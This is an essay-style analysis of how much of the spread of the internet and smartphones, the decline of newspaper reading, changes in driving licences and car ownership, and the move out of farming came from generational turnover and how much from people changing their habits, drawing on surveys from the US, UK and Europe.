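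Turnover alone would have spread both technologies much more slowly. If nobody who was an adult in 2000 had started or stopped using the internet after that year, but new adults had still adopted it at the rate they did, turnover would have added 30 points and about 79% of adults would be online in 2026. Americans actually reached 79% in 2011. Similarly, if nobody who was an adult in 2011 had gained or given up a smartphone after that year, turnover would have raised ownership by 22 points, to 57%, by 2026. Ownership actually passed 57% in 2013.

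These hypothetical contributions are about twice as large as those in the table, even though young people behave identically in both. The difference comes from older people, most of whom caught up with the young in reality.

### The people over 65 are not the same people

The column for people aged 65 and over rises from 14% in 2000 to 89% in 2026 partly because the bracket now contains different people. The rise therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of older people learned to use the internet. Anyone who was over 65 in 2000 is now over 90 or dead. Nearly everyone in the bracket today was between 39 and 64 in 2000, and going by the rates for those ages, about 55% of them were already online then.

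About 40 of the 75 points came from a change in who was in the age bracket, and the other 35 or so came from today's older people going online after 2000. The 55% is probably too low for those who survived, because people with more schooling and money tend to live longer and were more likely to be online. Starting from a higher figure would reduce the 35 points.

To see how much the same people switched, we have to follow them from one bracket to the next as they age.

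| Age in 2000 | Online in 2000 | Age later | Online later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 70% | 30–41 in 2012 | about 91% |
| 29–43 | about 61% | 50–64 in 2021 | 96% |
| 50–64 | 46% | 65–79 in 2015 | at least 63% |

The last figure is a minimum because the bracket for 2015 also includes people over 80, who used the internet less. Almost everyone who was middle-aged in 2000 went on to use the internet. Use also rose a lot among people who were approaching retirement in 2000, but more slowly, and many of them were still offline in their seventies.

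Polls that sort people by generation avoid the problem because a person's generation doesn't change. Pew Research Center's *Millennials stand out for their technology use* (2019) reported that 25% of baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, owned a smartphone in 2011 and 68% did in 2019. A few boomers died in those eight years, but nearly all of the 43-point increase must come from boomers who started using smartphones. Facebook use in the generation before them rose from 22% to 37% in four years.

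The 65-and-over age bracket is also less misleading for smartphones, because the period is shorter and few people of any age owned one at the start. Pew Research Center found that one in five Americans aged 50 or over owned a smartphone in 2011, which implies that about a quarter of those aged 50 to 64 did. That group is now aged 65 to 79, and at least 79% of them own one.

A change in survey method affects both series. The pollsters interviewed people by telephone until 2021 and moved to web and paper questionnaires in 2023. Internet use among people aged 65 and over rose from 75% to 88% between those two polls, after rising by only two points in the previous two years. Some of that jump may have occurred because different people answer different kinds of survey. The change in method probably doesn't explain all of it, because the pollsters offered telephone interviews again from 2024 and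 the figure stayed at around 90%.

### Surveys of people over 40

Several European studies focus on older people, and some survey the same people more than once. The German Ageing Survey asked people aged 40 to 85 whether they had internet access at home or at work. Huxhold, Hees and Webster (2020), in *Towards bridging the grey digital divide*, compared the 2,756 people who answered in 2002 with 4,248 who answered in 2014. Access rose from 29% to 74%.

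They treated these as two separate samples rather than as a panel, so their comparison gives only a minimum for how many people switched. People between 40 and 51 in 2014 had been too young for the survey in 2002, and if ages are spread evenly they make up about 26% of the later group. Even if all of them had access and nobody who left the age range had ever had it, generational replacement could have added only 26 points. At least 19 of the 45 points must therefore have come from Germans over 40 who got access during those 12 years. The true number was surely higher, since some of those who left the age range had been online.

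The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe interviews the same people repeatedly. *From Online to Offline and Vice Versa* (König and Seifert, 2020) used it to follow 34,149 people aged 50 or over in 13 countries between 2013 and 2015, with interviews usually about 23 months apart. The share who had gone online in the past seven days rose from 51% to 53%.

Roughly one person in seven had started or stopped using the internet between the two interviews, although the total online rose by only two points. Of those interviewed, 6% had been online at the first interview but not at the second, so about 8% must have gone the other way. This works out at about 9% of non-users starting each year and about 6% of users stopping.

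If those two rates continued and nobody entered or left the population, use would level off at about 58%, where as many people would start as stop. Any further growth would have to come from turnover, as people who had been online at work turned 50 and the oldest died. The seven-day rule inflates both rates, because a regular user who was offline for the week before the second interview, perhaps in hospital or on holiday, counts as having stopped.

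In England, the trend in older people's internet use depended on when they were born. In *Digital inclusion in later life*, Matthews, Nazroo and Marshall (2018) fitted a growth curve to frequent internet use in each birth cohort from 2002 to 2012. They used six rounds of the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, which interviews people aged 50 and over every two years. Use rose faster in the younger cohorts. In the older ones it rose at first and then began to fall, and poor health was a key influence on the trend. Women and poorer people used the internet less in every cohort.

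The standard diffusion models assume that nobody who adopts a technology ever stops using it. This causes little error for hybrid corn, because farmers who found it profitable had no reason to go back. The assumption is less safe for a technology that people have to keep seeing, remembering and paying for.

### Why late adopters started and why some stopped

Jobs brought many people online and helped keep them there. König and Seifert found that people who had retired between the interviews had about 50% higher odds of stopping internet use than people whose working status hadn't changed. The odds were similar for people who had left work for other reasons. In the first American smartphone survey, 48% of full-time employees owned a smartphone but only 13% of retirees did, though much of that difference was due to age.

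Families had a mixed effect on whether older people went online. Older Europeans were more likely to start using the internet when a child moved further away, and less likely when a child moved closer. König and Seifert interpreted this as people needing the internet to keep in touch at a distance but being able to visit children who live nearby. Losing a partner made no clear difference. In the German survey, looking after grandchildren was associated with internet access only in the oldest group, aged 70 to 85.

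Income mattered most for smartphone ownership among older Americans. In 2011, among those with household incomes below $30,000, 39% of people under 30 owned a smartphone, compared with 4% of people over 65. Two years later, Pew Research Center's *56% of American adults are now smartphone owners* found that young adults were very likely to own one whatever their income, while ownership among older people was still somewhat concentrated among the well-off.

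Huxhold and colleagues expected falling prices to weaken the effect of income on internet access between 2002 and 2014, but they found no change. In both years, Germans with incomes well above average had nearly three times the odds of access as people with average incomes. Differences by schooling did shrink, and the gap between men and women fell from 9 percentage points to under 3.

Touchscreens probably helped older people too, though the evidence is only suggestive. In 2019 baby boomers were 25 percentage points less likely than millennials to own a smartphone but almost equally likely to own a tablet (52% against 53%). Phones also let some older people go online without buying a computer or learning to use one. Between 2013 and 2026, the share of Americans aged 65 and over who had a smartphone but no home broadband rose from 3% to 16%.

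The pandemic's effect is hard to measure. Between early 2019 and early 2021, while the American polls were still conducted by telephone, internet use rose by eight percentage points among people aged 50 to 64 but by only two among those over 65. If lockdowns pushed large numbers of the oldest Americans online, they did so after early 2021, when the change in polling method hides the effect. In Britain, use among people aged 75 or over had already risen from 29% in 2013 to 54% in 2020.

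As banks and public offices moved their services online, they also pushed some of their customers to go online. But people could still ask a relative to use the services for them or keep an old device. In 2026, 14% of Americans over 65 had a mobile phone that wasn't a smartphone.

People whose health or finances had worsened were more likely to stop. The odds of stopping were about 26% higher for Europeans whose grip strength, measured as a sign of physical health, had clearly weakened between interviews. They were 28% higher for people who said their household was finding it harder to make ends meet. People whose grip had strengthened were more likely to start, which suggests that some of those who stop might come back.

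### Who is still offline

Knowles, Steptoe and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Differences in Internet Use Amongst Older Adults*, tried to explain the age gap that remained in England. They used answers from 6,373 people interviewed between late 2021 and early 2023 for the tenth round of the English ageing study.

| | 50–64 | 65–79 | 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the internet | 1.7% | 7.5% | 32.3% |
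| Use it daily | 94.1% | 81.8% | 49.2% |

The main divide between age groups is at around 80, rather than 65. Knowles and colleagues then adjusted the comparison for wealth, sex, marriage, mobility, long-term illness and other characteristics to see how much of the age gap each could account for. Only three made much difference: poor scores on tests of memory and verbal fluency, less education, and not having a paid job. Each accounted for 5.5% to 7.8% of the gap, and all the characteristics together accounted for 16.3%.

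Poor eyesight, stiff fingers, loneliness and depression were all associated with lower use, but they explained little of the age gap, partly because few people had the more serious problems. For instance, only about 5% had trouble picking up a small coin.

This leaves more than 80% of the gap unexplained, and a cohort effect is the obvious candidate explanation. Someone aged 85 in 2022 turned 60 in 1997 and might have retired without ever needing the internet at work, while someone aged 70 probably had to use it for a decade or more. Two of the three characteristics that did matter also depend partly on when people were born or on their working lives. Older cohorts left school earlier, and Campens, Vercruyssen and colleagues (2024) found in *Inequalities in internet use among older people between 2004 and 2021* that internet use in Belgium differed greatly by schooling. Among people aged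 80 and over with limited education, 80% did not use the internet.

But a single round of interviews can't separate the effect of being 85 from the effect of having been born in 1937, and memory tests measure only some of what changes with age. Matthews and colleagues found declining internet use among the oldest cohorts, which is evidence that ageing itself takes some people offline. If so, generational turnover won't close the gap completely, because people who are now 60 and online every day will also face illness and forgetfulness in their eighties.

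Persuasion may not bring many more older people online. According to British research that Knowles and colleagues cite, 84% of offline people over 60 say nothing could motivate them to go online, compared with 63% of all offline people. In the United States, internet use among people aged 65 and over has stayed between 88% and 90% since 2023.

### Being online and living online

Almost every American is now online, but some use the internet much more than others. Pew Research Center's *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides* reported that 41% of adults said in 2025 that they were online "almost constantly".

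| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the internet at all (2025) | 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| Online almost constantly (2025) | 63% | 54% | 33% | 14% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest age groups is 9 percentage points for using the internet at all and 49 for using it almost constantly. Older people took up the internet but not young people's habits. If they never adopt those habits, how far near-constant use spreads will depend on generational turnover.

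If everyone kept their present habit for life and new adults continued to start at 63%, the total would rise each year by about a sixtieth of the difference between 63% and 14%, or 0.8 points. At that rate, it would take more than 25 years to get from 41% to the low sixties.

Near-constant use was about the same in 2025 as in 2023 and 2024. That doesn't rule out generational turnover, which would have added only 1.6 points in two years, less than the survey's margin of error of 1.9. The gap between young and old could also be mostly an effect of age. A 25-year-old may be online all day because of her job and her friends' habits, and may stop when she retires. Pollsters would have to follow the same cohorts for about a decade to find out.

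The English answers suggest that the obstacles to going online differ from the obstacles to doing more there. Knowles and colleagues asked people why they didn't use the internet more. Among those who seldom or never went online, people over 80 were no more likely than people in their fifties to blame poor computer skills (just over 40% did, compared with just under 50%). Among regular users, though, 43% of people over 80 said that their skills held them back, compared with 13% of those aged 50 to 64. Many older people had learned enough to get online but not enough to do everything they wanted there.

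### The slow death of the daily newspaper

Generational replacement played a much larger part in the decline of newspaper reading. In 1972, 69% of American adults read a newspaper every day, but only 21% did in 2021, according to General Social Survey figures in Demo Memo's *Most Americans Rarely or Never Read* (2022). The share who never read one rose from 4% to 40%.

The media researcher Wolfram Peiser studied the same survey from 1972 to 1996 and attributed the decline in newspaper reading mainly to cohort replacement, with each new group of young adults less likely to start reading a paper. Morton (2002), in *Why Circulation Keeps Dropping*, summarised his results for the newspaper trade. Daily reading fell from 47% to 18% among people aged 18 to 22 over those years, while it rose from 75% to 78% among people aged 73 to 77.

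One reason, the political scientist Martin Wattenberg argued in *Is Voting for Young People*, is that most people either form the habit of reading a daily paper by voting age or never do, and those who form it generally keep it for life. Readership by generation fits this fairly well. According to Demo Memo's *Everyday Newspaper Readers Are Disappearing* (2019), 10% of millennials read a paper daily in 2016, compared with 15% of Generation X, 30% of baby boomers and 38% of those born earlier.

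A more recent decomposition covers both newspapers and computers. Hout (2020), in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, compared how strongly 276 survey items varied with the year of the interview and with people's year of birth. For each item he fitted three models, one using the survey year, one using the birth cohort and one using both. He then took the improvement in R², the share of variation between people that a model accounts for, from adding each factor to the other:

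net cohort = √(R² of both − R² of year alone)

net period = √(R² of both − R² of cohort alone)

The spread of computers and the decline of newspaper reading were the two biggest changes in the survey. Both had strong period components, but their cohort components were stronger. Across all the items, cohort differences were larger than period differences 69% of the time.

Hout's results are consistent with the finding that most people who went online did so by switching. His cohort component is large if birth year helps predict whether someone uses a computer, given the year of the interview. A lasting gap between old and young will make it large even when every cohort is adopting quickly. His figures therefore show how far generations differ, but not how many points of a rise or fall came from one generation replacing another. He also left age out of these models, so some of the cohort component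 may be an effect of age.

The accounting identity can express the contributions of turnover and habit change in percentage points, but over the full half-century it would attribute nearly all of the change to turnover whether or not people changed their habits, because about four fifths of the adult population had been replaced. A shorter period is more informative. Between 2000 and 2016, daily newspaper reading fell from 37% to 20%. If adult ages are spread evenly, newcomers made up about 27% of the 2016 adult population, and most of them were millennials, 10% of whom read a paper every day.

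The split depends on the unknown share of daily readers among the people who died in those years. If 60% were daily readers, which seems reasonable given how much older Americans read in the 1990s, turnover accounts for 12 of the 17 points and switching for 5. If only 50% were, each accounts for about half. Either way, turnover accounts for a much larger share than it did for smartphones, where it was less than a fifth of the rise.

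Some existing readers also gave up newspapers. Pew Research Center found that among Americans born before 1946, the most faithful readers, the share who had read a newspaper the previous day dropped from 65% in 1998 to 53% in 2008. Levine noted smaller falls within several generations after 2002 in *Generational change and the state of the press*, but he too concluded that replacement was the main cause.

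Peiser found that newspaper readership held roughly steady from 1982 to 1991, although cohorts of keen readers were dying throughout. Changes in people's habits within cohorts must have offset the loss, and Morton guessed that colour printing and heavier promotion helped. Generational replacement had a steadier effect than changes in habits, as in Firebaugh's study of gender roles.

An old habit can last for decades after its replacement arrives. Someone who went online in 1998 didn't have to cancel the newspaper, so the internet could spread through people changing their habits, while newspaper reading declined mostly through new generations replacing old ones. This kind of decline can also speed up, because children tend to pick up newspaper reading from their parents, and fewer children started once their parents' generation had stopped taking a paper.

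## Cars and driving licences among young people

Newspaper reading declined mainly because each new group of young adults was less likely to start. In the 2010s, many commentators expected driving to decline in the same way. Young Americans and Britons were less likely to have a driving licence than their parents had been at the same age. If they went through life without cars, generational turnover would gradually end mass car ownership, even if no existing driver gave up their car.

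*Generational Trends in Vehicle Ownership and Use* (Knittel and Murphy, 2019) recounts that two American articles from 2012 described young people as a risk-averse "go nowhere generation" and a "cheapest generation" with no interest in large purchases such as cars or houses. In the University of Michigan's *Fewer young, but more elderly, have driver's license*, the transport researcher Michael Sivak offered the explanation that people who could keep in touch online might have less need to meet in person, and that some young people felt driving got in the way of texting.

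Licence counts seemed to support the idea. *Recent Decreases in the Proportion of Persons with a Driver's License* (Sivak and Schoettle, 2016) compared the share of Americans with a licence at each age between 1983 and 2014. The table below adds figures for 2003 from the Federal Highway Administration's *Distribution of Licensed Drivers* (2004) and for 2024 from the same agency's *Licensed Drivers* (2026).

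| Age | 1983 | 2003 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 46% | 31% | 25% | 26% |
| 19 | 87% | 74% | 69% | 69% |
| 20–24 | 92% | 81% | 77% | 81% |
| 25–29 | 96% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| 35–39 | 95% | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| 60–64 | 84% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 70 and over | 55% | 76% | 79% | 87% |

Some commentators made the fall look larger than it was. Planetizen, an urban planning news site, repeated a claim that 77% of Americans aged 16 to 44 had a licence in 2014, down from 92% in 1983. Those are Sivak and Schoettle's figures for people aged 20 to 24. If each year of age counts equally, their tables imply a fall from about 91% to 80% for people aged 16 to 44.

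Between 2008 and 2014, licence holding fell in every age group under 70, including by three percentage points among people aged 50 to 54. Most people in that group had been driving for decades, so the tastes of a new generation can't explain the fall.

In Britain, the fall among the young was proportionately steeper. The share of people aged 21 to 29 with a driving licence fell from 75% in 1992–94 to 63% in 2014 (Forster, 2018, *Study provides the lowdown on young people's travel patterns*). Among those aged 17 to 20, it fell from 48% in the early 1990s to 29% in 2014 (Auto Express, *Number of young adults with driving licences falls by 40 per cent*). People aged 17 to 29 also made 36% fewer car trips in 2010–14 than people of that age did in the late 1990s.

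### Delay or rejection

When fewer young people have licences, they may be starting to drive later, or some may never start. These two possibilities look the same at first but have very different consequences.

Suppose adult ages are spread evenly from 18 to 78, and everyone used to get a licence at 18, but now a quarter of each new cohort doesn't. If these people never learn to drive, the share of adults with a licence falls by about 0.4 points a year for 60 years, until it is 25 points lower. If they are only waiting until they turn 23, the share falls at the same rate for five years and then stops, about 2 points below where it began.

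For the first five years, nobody could use licence counts to tell the two cases apart, even with a separate figure for every age. Researchers could ask young people about their plans, but otherwise they have to wait to see what the same cohort does when it is older.

### What happened to the teenagers of 2003

Enough time has passed to check this for the older members of the millennial generation, which was born from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. The Federal Highway Administration's *Distribution of Licensed Drivers* (2025) gives licensing rates for 2023, which we can compare with those for 2003 and 1983.

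| Born | Licensed when young | Licensed 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| About 1964 | 87% at age 19 | 92% at 35–39 |
| About 1984 | 74% at age 19 | 92% at 35–39 |
| 1959–1963 | 92% at 20–24 | 93% at 40–44 |
| 1979–1983 | 81% at 20–24 | 92% at 40–44 |

At 19, Americans born around 1984 were 13 percentage points less likely to have a driving licence than those born 20 years earlier had been at that age. By their late thirties the gap had closed. For people born between 1979 and 1983, an 11-point gap shrank to about one point. The comparison is approximate, because the agency divides the number of licences by population estimates rather than following individuals, and immigrants join each cohort over time. But young Americans clearly had fewer licences mainly because they were getting them later.

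Americans born around 1984 took a long time to catch up with earlier generations. In 2014, when they were about 30, they were still some ten percentage points less likely to have a licence than people of the same age in 1983. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that many of them would never drive.

A small part of the fall may be permanent. In 2024, 8% of Americans aged 35 to 39 had no licence, compared with 5% in 1983.

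Members of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2012, are getting driving licences later than millennials did, but they have caught up with the older millennials by their mid-twenties. In 2024, 69% of 19-year-olds had a licence, five percentage points fewer than in 2003. Among people aged 20 to 24, the rate was 81% in both years, and 24-year-olds were slightly more likely to have a licence in 2024.

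We can also estimate the switching rate from the tables for 2023 and 2024, since the 18-year-olds in the first are the 19-year-olds in the second. Their licence rate rose from 60% to 69% in that year, so about a fifth of those without a licence got one. The switching rate was similar for people going from 19 to 20, and about 15% for those going from 23 to 24. In *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), the Federal Highway Administration described the fall in teenage licences since 2004 as a likely sign that people now get them later in life.

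### The generation that did change driving

Generational turnover changed who drove throughout this period, mostly by adding drivers. The share of American women aged 80 to 84 with a licence rose from 63% in 2003 to 81% in 2023. The women in that age group in 2023 had been 60 to 64 in 2003, when 90% of them had a licence.

Driving increased among older women because women who had driven for most of their lives replaced an older generation in which many had never driven. Women learning to drive late in life can't explain the increase, since some women gave up driving as they aged.

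These older drivers offset most of the decline in young drivers. The share of Americans aged 14 and over with a licence was 85% in both 2003 and 2024. The larger generational change was among people in their seventies and eighties, and commentators who looked for a new generation's habits among teenagers overlooked it.

### Comparing millennials with similar baby boomers

Getting a driving licence is roughly equivalent to using another technology for the first time, but licence data don't show whether people own a car or how far they drive. Knittel and Murphy studied both using the National Household Travel Survey, in which the US Department of Transportation asks households about their vehicles and journeys. They combined the surveys from 1990, 1995, 2001, 2009 and 2017 to observe several generations while each was young.

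They assigned each household to the generation of its eldest member and estimated an equation of this form:

vehicles = β0 + β1 × millennial + β2 × Generation X + γ × circumstances

"Millennial" is 1 for a millennial household and 0 for any other. "Generation X" is coded the same way for the generation between baby boomers and millennials. So β1 measures how many more vehicles a millennial household has than a baby boomer household that matches it on characteristics including income, education, age, size, make-up, location and survey year. Knittel and Murphy then did the same for the miles each person drove.

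| Millennials compared with baby boomers | Vehicles per household | Miles driven per person each year |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, unadjusted | −0.39 | −1,517 |
| All ages, adjusted | −0.17 | +172 |
| Ages 18–37, unadjusted | −0.07 | −1,824 |
| Ages 18–37, adjusted | −0.03 | +601 |
| Matched pairs | +0.04 | +2,234 |

The first row compares young millennials with boomers of all ages. Many of those boomers are middle-aged, and young people in any generation own fewer cars. Limiting the comparison to people under 38 removes most of the gap in ownership. Adjusting for circumstances as well leaves a difference of 0.03 vehicles, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Knittel and Murphy repeated this with census data on nearly two million young households and found a detectable but tiny gap of 0.016 vehicles.

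For the last row, they paired each millennial with the most similar member of the older generation. The pairs had to be close in education, inflation-adjusted income, household size, age, stage of family life and whether they lived in a city. In this comparison, millennials owned slightly more vehicles and drove over 2,000 more miles a year.

If millennials do without cars by staying single and living in cities, comparing only people with the same marital status and location removes part of the generational change. Knittel and Murphy therefore estimated how much millennials differed in these choices and multiplied each difference by its effect on car ownership.

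Millennials were about four percentage points more likely than comparable boomers to live in an urban area, and urban households owned about 0.17 fewer vehicles. City living therefore lowered millennials' average by around 0.007 vehicles per household. They were also about two points less likely to have married by their mid-thirties, which lowered the average by another 0.001. Including the effects of household size, children and income, Knittel and Murphy estimate a total reduction of 0.0116 vehicles per household, under 1% of the average of 1.39. Their confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 2%.

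Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Knittel and Murphy report that Kurz, Li and Vine (2018) examined household spending and found that millennials spent about as much on vehicles as earlier generations had. Leard and colleagues (2019) used data from before the 2008 recession to estimate how driving depends on people's circumstances, then used those estimates to predict later mileage. Economic factors accounted for most of the changes, so generational tastes could explain little.

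Knittel and Murphy found no statistically significant difference in income between millennials and comparable boomers. They estimated that millennial households had about 2% more income when they measured the difference in percentages, but about $700 less when they measured it in dollars. This doesn't support the common explanation that millennials were too poor to buy cars because many of them started work during or after the financial crisis.

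In their ownership figures, Knittel and Murphy assign each household to the generation of its eldest member, so a 25-year-old who lives with her parents counts as part of their generation. This leaves many of the young people most likely to be putting off a car out of their own generation's figures. Knittel and Murphy also list only people born from 1980 to 1984 as millennials, so their results seem to cover just the oldest part of that generation.

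The unadjusted figures also matter for forecasting traffic, because traffic depends on how much people actually drive. Millennials under 38 drove about 1,800 fewer miles a year than boomers under 38. Part of this gap is due to age, since the youngest boomers in the data were 26 and the youngest millennials were 18. The rest could still matter for as long as the circumstances behind it last.

### Did young Britons catch up too?

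*How General are Generational Trends in Vehicle Ownership and Use?* (Jarvis, 2022) repeated the analysis for the United Kingdom, using almost 400,000 responses to the National Travel Survey between 1985 and 2020. It included young adults who still lived with their parents.

Millennials were 26 percentage points less likely than boomers to have a licence. The gap fell to 15 points after Jarvis adjusted for age, and to 10 after he also adjusted for income, work, housing and family. It disappeared when he compared only people aged 26 to 39. Millennials also drove 2,777 fewer miles a year than boomers overall, but among people aged 26 to 39, they drove only about one mile less than boomers of the same age and circumstances.

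This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jarvis adjusted every comparison for the year of the survey. The youngest boomers turned 40 in 2004 and the oldest millennials turned 26 in 2007, so the two generations were never in the 26–39 group in the same year. If driving became less common among everyone of that age between the 1990s and the 2010s, the change would appear in his results as an effect of the survey year rather than of generation. This is the usual difficulty with separating the effects of age, period and cohort.

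Knittel and Murphy had the same problem, but they also tried replacing the survey year with each state's economic output and unemployment rate. The difference in vehicle ownership was still almost exactly zero. The evidence that millennials caught up is therefore stronger for the United States, where licence counts also show it directly.

Jarvis found a larger gap for Generation Z, who were 15 points less likely than boomers to have a licence even after all his adjustments. But none of them had turned 24 by 2020, so he couldn't check whether they would catch up in their late twenties and thirties.

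More recent British figures are mixed. The RAC Foundation's *Young driver fact sheet* (2020) reported that licence holding among people aged 17 to 24 rose between 2016 and 2019, from 43% to 46% for men and from 41% to 44% for women. AM Online's *DfT report shows spike in young drivers passing driving test* (2019) reported that licence holding among people aged 17 to 20 rose by eight percentage points in 2018, according to the National Travel Survey. Official licence records suggested only a small increase, so much of the jump was probably chance. Transport for London's *Travel in London 2024* (2024) reported that licence holding among people in their late teens and twenties has fallen by about four percentage points since 2010.

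Mass car ownership continues in England. The Department for Transport's *NTS 2025* (2026) found that 25% of households had no car, compared with 48% of British households in 1971. The share with two or more cars rose from 8% to 33%, although it has levelled out in recent years. The Department for Transport also reported that 79% of men and 69% of women in England had a full licence in 2025. Eight years earlier, the figures in the RAC Foundation's *Cost keeping down number of young drivers* (2017) were 80% and 67%.

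### London

The best evidence that some young people are giving up cars for good comes from London, where licence holding fell among people in their thirties as well as younger adults.

| Age | Full licence in 2019/20 | Full licence in 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|
| 17–19 | 14% | 9% |
| 20–29 | 53% | 46% |
| 30–39 | 69% | 64% |

Londoners in their thirties also made half as many car trips in 2023/24 as people of that age had ten years earlier, while the age group's trips by all forms of transport fell by 24%. Since 2010, London's population has grown by 11% and its number of cars by 1%. In England as a whole, the number of cars grew by 15%, almost twice as fast as the population.

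If young Londoners are only delaying learning to drive, the delay is long. Transport for London suspects that delay is part of the explanation, because the pandemic created a backlog of driving tests and many people have been short of money. A city's population also changes quickly. Someone who has a child and wants a car may move to a town with more parking, and a newcomer without a licence may replace them. The share of Londoners in their thirties with a licence could then stay low even if most people who lived there in their twenties eventually learned to drive elsewhere.

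Transport for London says it can't tell how much of the change comes from established households giving up cars and how much from new households without cars replacing them. So even in London, people may be changing their habits less than the totals suggest.

### Why young people put off driving

Surveys suggest that most young people who don't drive are not against driving. In 2017, the RAC Foundation's director, Steve Gooding, said that almost 95% of people aged 17 to 20 without a licence would get one if they could, and that many were "simply being priced off the road". More recently, 38% of 17- to 20-year-olds who weren't learning to drive gave the cost of learning as a reason. About a quarter said they were too busy, and a similar share said friends and family could drive them.

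Not everyone is waiting for prices to fall. *Millions back away from learning to drive* (Visavadia, 2025) reported a survey in which almost a quarter of Britons aged 18 to 30 had no licence and didn't want one. Whether people want a licence at 20 is not a very good guide to what they will do at 35, because they may not yet know where they will live or whether they will have children.

Many young people also have access to a car they don't own or drive. Jarvis found that members of Generation Z lived in households with more cars than boomers did, probably because many still lived with their parents. Even in London, 60% of people aged 17 to 24 lived in a household with a car in 2023/24.

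The RAC Foundation's *Young Adults' Licence-Holding and Driving* (2017) linked the decline in driving among young Britons to the fact that they were staying in education longer and starting work, leaving home and having children later. These events often give people a reason to drive. According to the Department for Transport, adults with children made more trips as drivers in 2024 and 2025 than adults without them, whether they were married, divorced or had never married.

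If young people put off having children by five years, they may put off buying a car by about as long. But those who never have children, or who stay in a city centre, may never need a car. Putting off having children can therefore lead some people never to buy a car, even if they like cars as much as before.

### What a forecaster could have known

The figures available in 2003 supported at least three predictions of how many of that year's American 19-year-olds would have a driving licence in 2023, when they would be in their late thirties.

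| Assumption | Forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|
| They keep their rate at 19 for life | 74% |
| They gain as many points as the cohort 20 years older did | 79% |
| They become like people in their late thirties in 2003 | 92% |
| Actual rate | 92% |

The third assumption was right here, but it would have been badly wrong for the internet. Americans approaching retirement in 2000 were far more likely to be online 15 years later than people over 65 had been in 2000. So a forecaster can't assume either that young people will grow up to behave like their elders or that they won't.

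Young people's behaviour is a good guide to the future only if it lasts as they get older and their circumstances don't explain it. Forecasters can check whether it lasts by following cohorts that started behaving this way earlier. They can check whether circumstances explain it by comparing young people with older generations who had similar incomes, families and homes at the same age. They would need to make both checks for students who use AI chatbots today, whose habits may change once they graduate.

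Circumstances matter especially for cars because a car is expensive and lasts for years. A person can try a website in a minute, but to drive she has to pay for lessons, pass a test, and then buy or borrow a car and insure it. In 2025, 44% of English households in the poorest fifth had no car, compared with 17% in the richest fifth. Young people's driving habits may therefore reflect their finances more than their generation.

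How much people drive can also change quickly without one generation replacing another. In the United States, annual miles driven per licensed driver peaked at about 15,000 in 2005. The figure fell by 11% in 2020 alone, when the pandemic kept drivers of all ages at home, and had recovered only to about 13,700 by 2024. Licence figures alone would not show this fall, and attributing it to millennials would mistake a change among existing drivers for a generational one.

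Car use also depends on roads and housing that outlast the people who use them. A young family that moves into a suburb without buses needs a car, just as the family that moved out did. Young American households in rural areas had about 0.3 more vehicles than otherwise similar urban ones. In inner London, where people can make many trips on foot or by train, 62% of households have no car, compared with 33% in the outer boroughs.

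New generations can change their habits more easily if streets and buildings change first. London limits parking at new housing developments, and Transport for London expects the effect on car ownership to continue as builders add more homes. If that works, car ownership will fall partly because new buildings replace old ones, at a pace that depends on construction rather than on births and deaths.

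## Leaving the farm

Leaving farming was harder for an Iowa farmer than switching to hybrid corn, which he could do by buying a different bag of seed. He had to find another occupation, often in another place, and compete for it with people who had trained for it. Economists call the movement of workers from agriculture into manufacturing and services structural transformation. Countries typically go through it as they grow richer, and generational turnover has accounted for a large part of it.

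Economists have usually explained the decline of farming by a falling need for farm workers. As farms became more productive, it took fewer people to feed a country, and as people grew richer, they spent a smaller share of their income on food. These changes explain why farm jobs disappear, but not whether farmers quit for factory work or farm until they retire while their sons take other jobs.

### Following cohorts from census to census

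Porzio and colleagues separated the two possibilities using censuses and labour force surveys from 52 countries, which hold about two thirds of the world's people. Each country's records span 27 years on average. The researchers studied men aged 25 to 59, most of whom had finished school and not yet retired. They left out women because few women were in the labour force in many countries, which makes it hard to follow a cohort of them from one sector to another.

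These censuses don't follow individuals, but they record ages, so researchers can follow a birth cohort. For each country, Porzio and colleagues estimated

log(farm share) = year effect + cohort effect + error

The farm share is the proportion of all men in a cohort who work in farming, fishing or forestry in a given year. The year effect is the same for all cohorts, and the cohort effect is the lasting gap between men born in different years. Because the equation uses logarithms, a fall from 40% to 20% counts the same as a fall from 10% to 5%.

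The change in the year effects measures switching, because it is the average rate at which men of the same cohort left farming. The rest of the decline is turnover, as young cohorts with low farm shares replaced old ones with high farm shares. Because both are annual rates, a longer gap between censuses doesn't raise turnover's share of the decline, whereas it does in the accounting identity.

On average, the farm share fell by 2.11% a year, and men leaving farming accounted for 0.92 percentage points of that. Turnover accounted for the other 56% of the decline. At 2.11% a year, the farm share halves in 33 years. It would have taken 75 years if existing workers had left farming as they did but newcomers had been just as likely to farm as the men they replaced.

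The average hides large differences between countries. In Brazil, most of the decline came from men who left farming during their working lives, and the farm share fell substantially within each cohort. In Indonesia, there was no systematic fall within cohorts. Men who started out as farmers generally stayed farmers, and agriculture shrank because younger men were less likely to go into it. (Some Indonesians may have left while others came back, since following a cohort reveals only the net change.)

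Porzio and colleagues point out that schooling rose more steeply in Indonesia over the period, while farm productivity grew faster in Brazil. A forecaster who used Brazil to predict what would happen in Indonesia would have expected middle-aged farmers to leave farming, but most stayed.

### Are older farmers different, or just stuck?

Older men might stay in farming because they lack the skills for other work, or because moving no longer pays at their age. Suppose moving to town costs a farmer $6,000 in travel, training and lost earnings, and he then earns $1,000 a year more. A 30-year-old recovers the cost by age 36, but a 55-year-old with the same skills who plans to stop work at 60 never does.

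To tell these apart, Porzio and colleagues had to separate the effect of age from the effect of birth year, which the data alone can't do. They assumed that at around 29, growing a year older makes no difference in itself to whether a man works on a farm. A man of that age has a long career ahead in which to recover the cost of moving, so he should respond to better jobs elsewhere about as readily as a man a year younger. In practice, they added two terms to the equation:

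γ1 × (age − 29.4)² + γ2 × (age − 29.4)³

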